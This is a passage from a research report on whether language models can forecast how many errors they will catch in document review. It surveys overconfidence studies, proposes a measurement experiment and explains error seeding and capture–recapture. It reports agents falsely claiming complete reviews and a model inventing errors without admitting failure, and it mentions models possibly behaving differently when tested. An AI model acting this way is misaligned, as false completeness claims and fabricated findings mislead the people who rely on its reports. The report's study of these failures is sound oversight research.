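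A reader who believed a false claim of completeness would expect a detection rate of about 68%, which is 26 percentage points too high. Unread files may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks also varied in difficulty. The proof review, for example, had hard-to-detect defects and an unusually large share of honest admissions.

The agents reported 83% of the defects for which the model had received all the evidence, and 2% of the others. They reported half of the defects overall, so they must have read the full evidence for about 60%. About four-fifths of the defects they missed were therefore ones whose evidence they had not fully read, and an accurate forecast would have depended mainly on how much the agent was going to read. But the agents described their coverage only afterwards, and nobody asked them what share of the defects they expected to find. Smyth and colleagues also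 chose large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

A model's review can look complete even when it has missed almost every error. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, had Gemini 3.0 Pro look for planted errors in academic papers. It found 18 of 30 errors in two small batches, but only 4 of 144 in six others. For those six, it reported invented errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers, and never said that anything had gone wrong. Parekh and colleagues attribute the failure to larger batches, but the failed batches had eight papers each and one of the successful ones had seven. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, so failed downloads seem a likelier cause, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out.

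### Predicted and actual success at programming

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments in which models predicted their own success. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and attempted the tasks separately. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Among the Claude models, the overestimate shrank steadily as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

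Most of the models still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. Barkan and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen solved task was given a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. As with confidence about individual errors, a model can rank the tasks perfectly even if all its probabilities are far too high.

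Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning in this experiment, because a model that reasons could solve the task before making its prediction. The same problem would arise in document review if a model could search the document for errors before making its prediction.

Newer models overestimate themselves too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on tasks that require typing commands into a computer terminal, based only on the task description. The table shows by how many percentage points the predicted success rate exceeded the real one.

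| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All the models predicted less success on the harder benchmark, but their actual success fell more than their predictions did. *Blind Spots* concludes that small models predict their own success less accurately than large ones. However, the same task is harder for a weaker model, so some of this difference may reflect difficulty rather than poorer self-knowledge.

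### Learning from failed contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether experience of success and failure improves models' predictions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. The model could see all earlier contracts and results.

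expected profit from accepting = p · 1 − (1 − p) · 1 = 2p − 1

A model whose only goal is to maximise its average profit should therefore accept a contract whenever p is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half. Accepting all of them, or a random half, would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its results perfectly would decline every contract it was going to fail and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

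GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. But these models hardly got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Accepting a random half of the contracts would earn nothing, so the profit must have come from an ability to tell the tasks apart that the models already had but didn't use when they accepted almost everything.

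The models' stated probabilities of success improved less than their decisions about which contracts to accept. After failing about half of their earlier contracts, all the models still predicted that they would solve more than half of the next ones. Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only a little, but it was so risk-averse that this small change led it to refuse many more contracts. So if a model reviewing documents started to pass more of them to a person, this would not show that it had learned how often it catches errors.

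With the contracts, the model also learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, which document reviewers rarely find out. A model that overlooks an altered clause learns nothing from the mistake unless someone finds the clause and shows it to the model.

### Confidence during and after a task

Working on a task can also give a model clues about whether it will succeed. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems, each of which could take dozens of steps. After every step, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve with familiarity. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on problems they went on to fail. Only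 GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, written for Carnegie Mellon University, Bittel describes a 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues at the university. People and four chatbots predicted how well they would do at answering trivia questions, forecasting football results and Academy Awards, and recognising sketches. Both groups tended to overestimate how well they would do. After the tasks, people adjusted their estimates towards their real scores, but the chatbots did not and, if anything, became more overconfident.

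Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10.0 of 20 sketches, recognised 0.9, and then estimated that it had recognised 14.4. Its overestimate grew from about 45 percentage points to 67. This result is extreme, since ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did.

Neither study involved searching a document for errors, but the chatbots' results are a reason to doubt that a model's estimate after a review will be more accurate than its forecast beforehand. Producing an answer for every sketch did not help Gemini recognize that its answers were wrong. A list of flags might mislead a model in a similar way, because the list doesn't include the errors the model missed.

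### Hard tests and easy tests

How much models overestimate their performance depends strongly on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions and recorded the confidence they stated with their answers, rather than predictions made in advance. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, an overestimate of 9 points. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where accuracy was only 59%. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading comprehension. This pattern, called the hard–easy effect, also appears when people predict whether they would notice a change.

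In one of the tests, which resembles document review, the models read answers from other models, about half of them deliberately false, and estimated the probability that each was correct. On average, these estimates were higher than the share of answers that were correct, so the models underestimated the number of errors.

Michael and colleagues also designed a test that varied only difficulty, because logic puzzles and science questions differ in other ways too. They told a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and state how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability came from life tables.

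| Allowed error | Stated confidence | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence generally fell as questions became harder, but by less than their accuracy did. Michael and colleagues measured this by calculating how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls in step with accuracy, and a coefficient of 1 means that confidence doesn't change. The coefficient averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of almost exactly 1 and stated about 80% confidence on average however hard the question was.

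Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

### An untested expectation about subtle errors and omissions

If the hard–easy effect extends to document review, models should overestimate themselves most on the errors they rarely catch, which include many omissions and subtle alterations. The two rows of the life expectancy results give a rough idea of the size. A straight line through them is

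stated = 29% + 0.56 · real

On this line, the stated and real figures are equal at about 66%. The next table applies the line to detection rates from earlier sections. The resulting predictions are hypothetical, since none of these models made any.

| Model and error | Measured detection rate | Prediction on this line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, missing words | 15% | 37% | +22 |
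| GPT-5.5, citation errors in astrophysics | 18% | 39% | +21 |
| GPT-4o, wrong page in a legal citation | 61% | 63% | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, extra words | 86% | 77% | −9 |
| GPT-5.5, mathematical errors in machine learning | 91% | 80% | −11 |

The real gaps could be larger, because a document does not show how well its errors are hidden. In the life expectancy test, the difficulty was clear from the question, since a guess is obviously more likely to be right within 20 years than within one. A model that cannot tell how subtle a document's errors are could give the same prediction for all of them, which would increase the first two gaps and might turn the last two into larger underestimates.

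The gaps could also be smaller. The line averages reasoning models with the others, but reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better. A model may also lower its prediction because its training data included statements that language models tend to miss omissions.

Confirming the expectation would reveal little by itself, because a reviewer who always gave the same prediction would produce the same pattern. Measuring how far the predictions fall as errors become harder to catch would be more informative.

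### Predictions about oneself and about AI in general

A model's accurate predictions of its own performance might reflect knowledge about itself, or general knowledge of which tasks are hard for language models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a test to separate these possibilities. They used nine evaluations of behaviour and ability, and 12 model entries, with three models entered twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

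In one evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly, and the user then disputes the answer. The evaluation measures how often the model abandons its correct answer in each subject. The model also predicts this rate for every subject, and its score is the correlation (r) between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measured rates, and 0 means they are unrelated. Blandfort and Pawar then asked for the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

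| Information given to the model | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Predictions were more accurate when the model saw the exact questions, but asking it about itself instead of asking the general question didn't improve them. This suggests that the models' predictions about themselves contained little extra information about the particular model. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the general question is better.

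In Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of single models, a model's predictions about itself correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25, an advantage of only 0.02 in predicting itself. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (+0.35), but this comparison favours the group because averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller ones, although the data are consistent with a small improvement.

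Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did make their predictions more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had seen the questions. On the evaluation of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Catching errors is also good, so a model might predict a higher detection rate for itself than for AI in general, but nobody has tested this.

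Other wordings may also produce more useful answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked 12 models about 38 tasks and found that the models' ratings of the effort each task required and of their own ability at it predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did. The advantage was greatest for open models and harder tasks. These ratings can help rank tasks, but a high effort rating is not an estimate of the percentage of errors a model will miss.

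### Whether knowing what is hard is enough

Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in each evaluation:

share specific to the model = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r_pool is 98% of c, the share specific to the model is about 4%.

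The figure for ability was about the same, because models largely agreed on which exam subjects were hard. The table shows how well different predictions matched a model's accuracy across subjects.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.06 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the questions | +0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | +0.40 |
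| Other models about themselves, averaged, after seeing the questions | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy, averaged | +0.83 |

The best predictions were made without asking the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly found that models have no privileged access to whether their individual answers are correct. For document review, this suggests a company could learn more about which errors its model will miss from tests of similar models than from asking the model itself.

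Error detection shows a similar pattern. All five models in the table of legal citations were best and worst at catching the same kinds of false citation, so anyone who knew the results for four could have predicted the order for the fifth.

But predicted rates can correlate highly with actual rates and still be too high or too low overall. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of Litvak's 100 errors in psychology papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Either model could rank the errors perfectly by how hard they are for language models and still be unable to tell which total was its own. To forecast its detection rate, a model also has to estimate its ability relative to other models, and overrating itself would distort that estimate.

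Models also need specific knowledge of themselves when behaviour differs widely between models. On evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, the share specific to the model reached about 97%. Something similar may be true of the narrow requests in Shin's radiology scenarios, where Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported the dangerous finding and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did.

### What training improves and what it leaves unchanged

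Training can make models' predictions follow their performance much more closely. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Before training, the models' stated predictions were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Some of the improvement may come from reading the trained predictions from the models' internal activity instead of asking for a number. The trained versions could no longer answer the questions, so a user would need to run them alongside the originals.

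On unfamiliar topics, the trained predictions mostly followed how consistently the model would give the same answer, which is different from whether the answer is right:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log pᵢ

M is the number of answer options and pᵢ is the probability that the model chooses option i. Consistency is 0 if the model chooses at random and 1 if it always chooses the same option. A model that gives 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one, has an accuracy of 1% and a consistency of 0.88.

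One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, made predictions on medical questions that correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. The predictions never fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, even for the many questions the model almost always got wrong, so training left it overconfident on those questions. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.99.

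Litvak's models missed much the same errors each time they reviewed a paper. A prediction based on the assumption that consistency indicates success would be most misleading about the errors a model never catches. It is unknown whether training on planted errors would have the same weakness, because Yax and colleagues used only factual questions and calculations.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used consistency as their target on purpose. Reinforcement learning has a model produce several answers and then strengthens the tendencies behind the better ones. In their version, the model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its answer. Repeated answers to the same question show how consistent the model really is about each sentence. The model also estimates what share of its confidence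 values match that consistency, and Liu and colleagues score this estimate:

Z = 1 − (estimated share − actual share)²

Answers whose confidence values match better than average receive a higher weight of 1 + Z. An exact estimate doubles the weight. If the model estimates 90% and the actual share is 50%, Z is 0.84 and the weight is 1.84, so even a large misjudgment lowers the weight by only 8% compared with an exact estimate.

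Liu and colleagues report results up to 63% better than standard reinforcement learning, along with improved self-assessment. After training on a single dataset, the gains carried over to other tasks. The method preserved accuracy and the agreement between confidence and accuracy, but it mainly aimed to make a model's stated confidence match its consistency. A model that overlooked the same missing clause every time it reviewed a document could meet that aim perfectly while stating that nothing was missing.

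Training a model to predict its own performance can also change that performance. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also altered it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The gains did not carry over broadly to other evaluations or other forms of the question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the risk of altered performance by checking whether a model keeps its original abilities after learning to assess its chances of success.

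*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that training a model to predict its own success requires a record, from outside the model, of which attempts succeeded. For document review, that would be a record of planted errors. If the training also changed how the model reviews documents, its developers would have to measure the detection rate again on documents the model had not seen.

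## How to measure the gap directly

A researcher can find out how far a model overestimates its ability to catch errors by asking it to predict what share it will catch, then measuring the share it catches in the same kind of document. This proposed experiment combines methods from studies of planted errors, self-prediction and software inspection, but no known study has combined them in this way.

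### Documents, errors and instructions

The experiment uses 200 documents of one kind, such as supply contracts. Each document has two versions, a clean control and a copy with exactly one planted error. The errors fall into four groups of 50, with examples in the table.

| | Obvious | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | A payment period of 30 days becomes 30 years | The same period becomes 45 days, while a schedule still gives 30 |
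| Omission | A whole clause disappears, although three others refer to it | One definition disappears, although a later clause depends on it |

A careful reader could find every error using only the contract. Two people who didn't plant the errors confirm each one and rate how hard it is to notice, because a researcher may misjudge which errors are obvious. In Zubeldia and colleagues' papers, models caught some subtle errors more often than clearer ones.

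The model reviews each version twice, in separate sessions. Under the open instruction, its task is to report everything that is wrong with the contract. Under the narrow instruction, its task is to summarize a clause that does not contain the error, but the instruction does not forbid it to mention anything else. With four kinds of error and two instructions, there are eight conditions, and the 400 versions produce 800 reviews.

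An LLM judge can compare the reviews with the list of planted errors, as long as people check some of its decisions. Alharbi counted an error as caught only if the review correctly identified where it was and what was wrong. He rechecked 63 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 92% of them. A judge that is wrong 8% of the time could shift a detection rate by up to eight percentage points if all its mistakes went in the same direction.

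### What to ask the model, and when

The model makes its predictions in a separate session. It receives the exact instruction used in the test, a sample contract that isn't part of the test, and a description of one kind of error. It then predicts, as percentages, how often its answer would mention the error in contracts that contain it and how often it would wrongly flag clean contracts. It doesn't see the test contracts, because it could start searching them for errors before predicting.

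The researcher should ask each question in several wordings and average the answers. Meyer and colleagues asked two models how likely their trivia answers were to be right, then asked again in equivalent ways, including how likely the answers were to be wrong. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, although the answers stayed the same. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrases expressing an attitude also raised the models' stated confidence and made it correspond less closely to their internal probabilities.

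The reviews take place in fresh sessions, so the model has no record of its prediction. After each open review, the researcher tells the model that half of the contracts contain one error, and the model states the probability that this contract contains an error it hasn't flagged. Telling the model earlier might make it flag more contracts. Without this information, the model would have to guess how common errors are, and its answer would reflect both that guess and its view of its own ability.

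Asking a model how many errors remain requires documents with several errors, such as a second set of 20 contracts with ten errors each. Wrong flags can distort this estimate. El Emam and colleagues warn that an inspector who reports many false defects may become too confident in the inspection. Suppose a model catches six of ten errors, raises four wrong flags and estimates that two errors remain. Its implied detection rate is 6 out of 8 (75%) if only correct flags count, but 10 out of 12 (83%) if all flags count. Comparing the estimate of two with the four errors the model missed is simpler.

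### Scoring the predictions

For each condition k, the experiment yields a predicted detection rate pₖ and a measured one dₖ. With K conditions of equal size, two averages summarise the difference:

overestimation = (1 / K) · Σₖ (pₖ − dₖ)

average error = (1 / K) · Σₖ |pₖ − dₖ|

In the overestimation figure, predictions that are too high in one condition can cancel those that are too low in another, so the average error is also needed. The correlation between pₖ and dₖ measures whether the model's predictions are higher for the errors it catches more often. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions with the same three measures.

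The table shows invented results for the open instruction.

| Error | Predicted | Measured | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious alteration | 90% | 95% | −5 |
| Subtle alteration | 80% | 65% | +15 |
| Obvious omission | 85% | 50% | +35 |
| Subtle omission | 75% | 30% | +45 |
| Mean | 82.5% | 60% | +22.5 |

The model overestimates its detection rate by 22.5 points on average, and its average absolute error is 25 points. Predicted and measured rates have a correlation of 0.85, but the predictions span only 15 points while the measured rates span 65. In a straight-line fit to the four conditions, the prediction falls by only 0.2 points for each one-point fall in the detection rate. The predictions roughly track which errors are hard for the model, but greatly understate how much harder they are.

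The experiment should score the predicted false alarm rates in the same way.

### How many errors the test needs

A measured detection rate varies by chance. The usual 95% interval around a rate D measured on n independent errors is

D ± 1.96 · √(D · (1 − D) / n)

If a model catches 60% of 200 errors, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 points. An overestimate of 22.5 points would be clear, but one of 5 points could be chance. For each group of 50 errors, the margin at the same catch rate is about ±14 points.

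The interval also widens if several errors share a document, because a model that handles one contract poorly may miss all of its errors. For m errors per document, the usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ, where ρ measures how similar the results are within a document. With ten errors per document and a ρ of 0.1, 200 errors provide as much information as about 105 independent ones, and the interval grows from ±7 to ±9 points.

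Repeated reviews of the same error are not independent either. Alharbi ran every review three times and in many versions, but his statistical analysis grouped the results by error, so that reviews of the same 145 errors did not count as thousands of independent results. In the proposed experiment, reviewing each contract three times would reduce the noise in each contract's result, but the sample size would still be 200 errors.

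The correlation is the least certain of the three scores, because its reliability depends on the number of conditions. With four conditions, even a correlation of 0.85 could easily be due to chance, since the usual significance test requires 0.95. With eight conditions, the test requires 0.71. Researchers mainly interested in the correlation should therefore add more kinds of error or document.

### Comparing the model with simpler forecasts

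A constant guess is the simplest baseline. In the invented example, predicting 50% for every condition gives an average error of 20 points, compared with the model's 25, and requires no knowledge of the model or the errors. But a constant guess can't rank the conditions, so the model's predictions might still help decide which parts of a contract a person should check.

The researcher can also repeat Blandfort and Pawar's control by putting the same questions to the model about capable AI models in general.

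Another model's forecast shows whether an outsider can predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself can. Blandfort and Pawar gave Claude Sonnet 4 a record of how a model had behaved in other situations. Its forecasts correlated at +0.28 with the model's later behaviour, compared with +0.19 when the model itself read the same record. The average measured behaviour of other models correlated at +0.53. A company that already has detection rates for several models should include their average as a baseline, since this requires no further testing.

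Models may predict their own behaviour better when asked to compare two situations than when asked for percentages. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would produce a behaviour more often, the answers correlated with the measured rates at +0.22, compared with +0.04 for direct estimates. Researchers could similarly ask a reviewing model whether it would catch more missing definitions or more altered dates. The answer wouldn't include an expected number for either, so it could only supplement the predicted rates.

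With so many possible questions and baselines, a researcher could find a flattering comparison by chance. Blandfort and Pawar chose their question wording on one part of the data and then tested it once on the rest. The same split would work with contracts.

### What "no errors found" is worth

The experiment can also test the reassurance that a user sees most often. Suppose half of the documents contain one error, the model flags 60% of those, and it wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Of 1,000 documents, 500 are clean and 450 of them pass without a flag. The other 500 are faulty and 200 of them pass. A document that passes is therefore clean with a probability of 450/650, or 69%. If e is the share of documents with an error, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the general formula is

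P(clean, given no flag) = (1 − e)(1 − F) / [(1 − e)(1 − F) + e(1 − D)]

If a model finds no errors in a document and assigns a 95% probability that it is clean, but the actual probability is 69%, the model is overconfident by 26 points. The probability was 50% before the review, so the review raised it by only 19 points.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for AI answers that people release without checking:

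remaining risk = e · (1 − D) / share of documents that pass

In the example, this gives 0.5 · 0.4 / 0.65, or 31%, which is 100% minus the 69%. The formula is convenient because a company can count how many documents pass, but the company still has to estimate how common errors are and how often the model catches them.

The value of a pass depends heavily on how common errors are, as these results for the same model show.

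| Documents with an error | Probability that a document that passes is clean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 36% |

The model's claim that a document it passes is 95% likely to be clean would be right if one document in ten had an error, so the researcher must tell the model how common errors are before judging its confidence. Once the model knows that half of the documents are faulty, its claim implies a detection rate. With the false alarm rate still at 10%, the claim is true only if the model flags about 95% of the faulty documents. It actually flags 60%, so it overestimates its detection rate by 35 points, which is more than the 26-point difference between the claimed 95% and the actual 69% chance that a passed document is clean.

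The calculation counts any flag on a faulty document as a detection. If the 60% covers only flags that point to the real error, some of the other faulty documents will be flagged for something else and won't pass. If 10% of them are wrongly flagged, the same rate as for clean documents, 180 faulty documents pass instead of 200 and the probability rises to 71%.

### Planting errors in real documents

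Companies usually want to know how many errors a model misses in their own documents, for which nobody has an answer key. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and developed error seeding, which Harlan Mills proposed. A tester looks for errors in a program that already contains unknown ones, after someone has added a known number of others. If the tester finds the same share of both kinds, then

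real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, works through an example with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones. The tester finds 25 errors, six of them planted. That is 30% of the planted errors, so dividing the 19 real errors found by 30% gives an estimate of 63 real errors, 17 too few. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been 80, and if four had been, it would have been 105. Because one or two errors can change the estimate this much, a company should plant many errors or combine the results from many documents.

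The method also depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) cites an argument by Musa and colleagues that planted errors are much easier to find. Suppose a model catches 16 of 20 planted errors (80%) and 30 real ones. The formula estimates 37.5 real errors, so about eight seem to remain. If the model actually catches only half of the real errors, there are 60, and 30 remain. The model's prediction would also seem more accurate than it was, because the researcher would compare it with a detection rate of 80% instead of 50%.

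### Estimating unseen errors from overlap

Another method requires no planted errors. Two reviewers check the same document independently, and the overlap between the errors they find suggests how many they both missed. Biologists call this capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen used the idea in 1896 for migrating fish, and Lincoln used it in 1930 for waterfowl.

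Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes how the mathematician George Pólya applied it to proofreaders in 1975. Let e now stand for the total number of errors. If the reviewers catch errors with probabilities p and q, they find about a = p · e and b = q · e errors. If they miss errors independently of each other, both find about c = p · q · e of them. The unknown probabilities then cancel out:

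e ≈ a · b / c

Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 · 50 / 40, or 75. Together they found 70 different errors, so they probably missed about five. The overlap also gives each reviewer's estimated detection rate. The first found 40 of the second's 50 errors, or 80%, and the second found 40 of the first's 60, or 67%. A researcher could compare these rates with each reviewer's prediction.

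The estimate is uncertain even if the independence assumption holds. In this example, the usual 95% interval for the total is about ±6, so the number missed by both could be anywhere from none to about 11. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends reporting such intervals instead of a single number.

With little overlap, the simple formula becomes unstable, and with none it divides by zero. The 1977 report therefore also gives a version for small samples:

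e ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

For the two reviewers, this again gives 75. If both reviewers find the same errors, the estimate of missed errors is zero under both formulas. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* calls the simple estimate misleading in such cases, because both searchers may have overlooked the same items.

### Why overlap usually gives too low an estimate

Two reviewers can work separately and still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a document has 50 easy errors that each reviewer catches 90% of the time and 50 hard ones that each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 50 errors, and about 41 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 61 errors, with about two missed by both reviewers, when the document actually has 100 and both missed about 41.

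Sorting the errors by difficulty and estimating each group separately would solve the problem in principle, and the 1977 report develops this idea. But in the example, the two lists would share only one hard error for every two such documents, which is far too few for a usable estimate.

Tests with people confirm the bias. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at a NASA centre who had inspected requirements documents, plain-language descriptions of what a program must do, with 15 to 29 known defects. They grouped the inspectors' lists into teams of different sizes and compared the estimates from several versions of capture–recapture with the real totals. Most estimates were too low. For teams of three, the median estimate was still 27% too low with a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. They concluded that no version was accurate enough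 with fewer than four inspectors.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports that the method underestimates the remaining faults. According to Briand and colleagues, the inspectors in that experiment read a text with grammar and spelling errors, so the task was unusually close to ordinary document review.

Models may share more blind spots than people do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three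 models from different companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human figures come from other research, though, and forecasters can be wrong in the same direction because an event surprised everyone.

Litvak tested seven general-purpose models on document review itself, some of them in two settings. In their better results, the models missed between 29% and 64% of the 100 planted errors. If their misses had been independent, all seven would have missed only about 0.3 of the 100 errors. In fact, there were at least nine errors that all seven missed, including the seven omissions that no system caught.

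Running one model twice is an even worse substitute for a second reviewer. Meyer and colleagues had each of their two models answer every trivia question three more times. For six of the 17 wrong answers, all three repetitions gave the same wrong answer. The lists of errors from repeated reviews could overlap almost completely, making it look as if no errors remain.

Pairing a model with a person can cause the opposite problem. According to the 1977 report, when two testers use different techniques, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high. Nguyen and colleagues found that human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs of a paper. If they also look for different kinds of problem, their small overlap would lead the formula to overestimate the number of undiscovered errors. A company can check for either bias by first trying the method on documents with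 planted errors.

### What could distort the result

Asking for a prediction may change the review. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge* found no effect on accuracy when models also had to state their confidence, but two of Warr and colleagues' models changed how readily they flagged hospital reports. The main experiment avoids this by using fresh sessions. In ordinary use, a person may ask for a prediction and a review in the same conversation. The researcher can measure the effect by repeating some reviews in the session that contains the prediction, then comparing detection rates and false alarms with those from the fresh sessions.

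The clean controls may contain real errors that nobody planted, so people should check every flag that matches no planted error before counting it as a false alarm. Adding such errors to the answer key, as El Emam and colleagues did, can make detection rates too high, because the key still omits any unplanted errors that everybody missed. It is safer to calculate the detection rate from the planted errors alone and use the discovered errors only to correct the false alarm count.

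Mistakes in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. A model that catches 120 of 200 planted errors has a measured rate of 60%, but if 10 of those it missed aren't really errors, its true rate is 120 out of 190, or 63%. Using another model to label the errors is not enough to prevent this. Meyer and colleagues had a model check claims from short biographies against Wikipedia, and it marked 20 as contradicted. They inspected those 20 by hand and changed 15 of the labels.

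The model may change during the experiment. Litvak notes that companies update some models without changing the names customers use. Researchers should therefore make the predictions and run the reviews within a few days of each other, and record the dates. A model may also recognise a test and work more carefully than usual, which Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out in their evaluations.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The defects in Briand and colleagues' documents were mistakes that had occurred during development, which researchers put back into the text. A company could do the same with mistakes its staff corrected in earlier drafts of contracts. Such errors are more realistic than invented ones, but they include only mistakes somebody noticed.

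Even realistic errors may occur in the wrong proportions, and the overall detection rate depends on the mix. Litvak considered estimating the natural mix from the errors that models find in real papers. If models catch 10% of some type, a researcher would multiply the number found by ten to estimate the total. He points out that this fails for any type that no model catches, because zero times any number is still zero.
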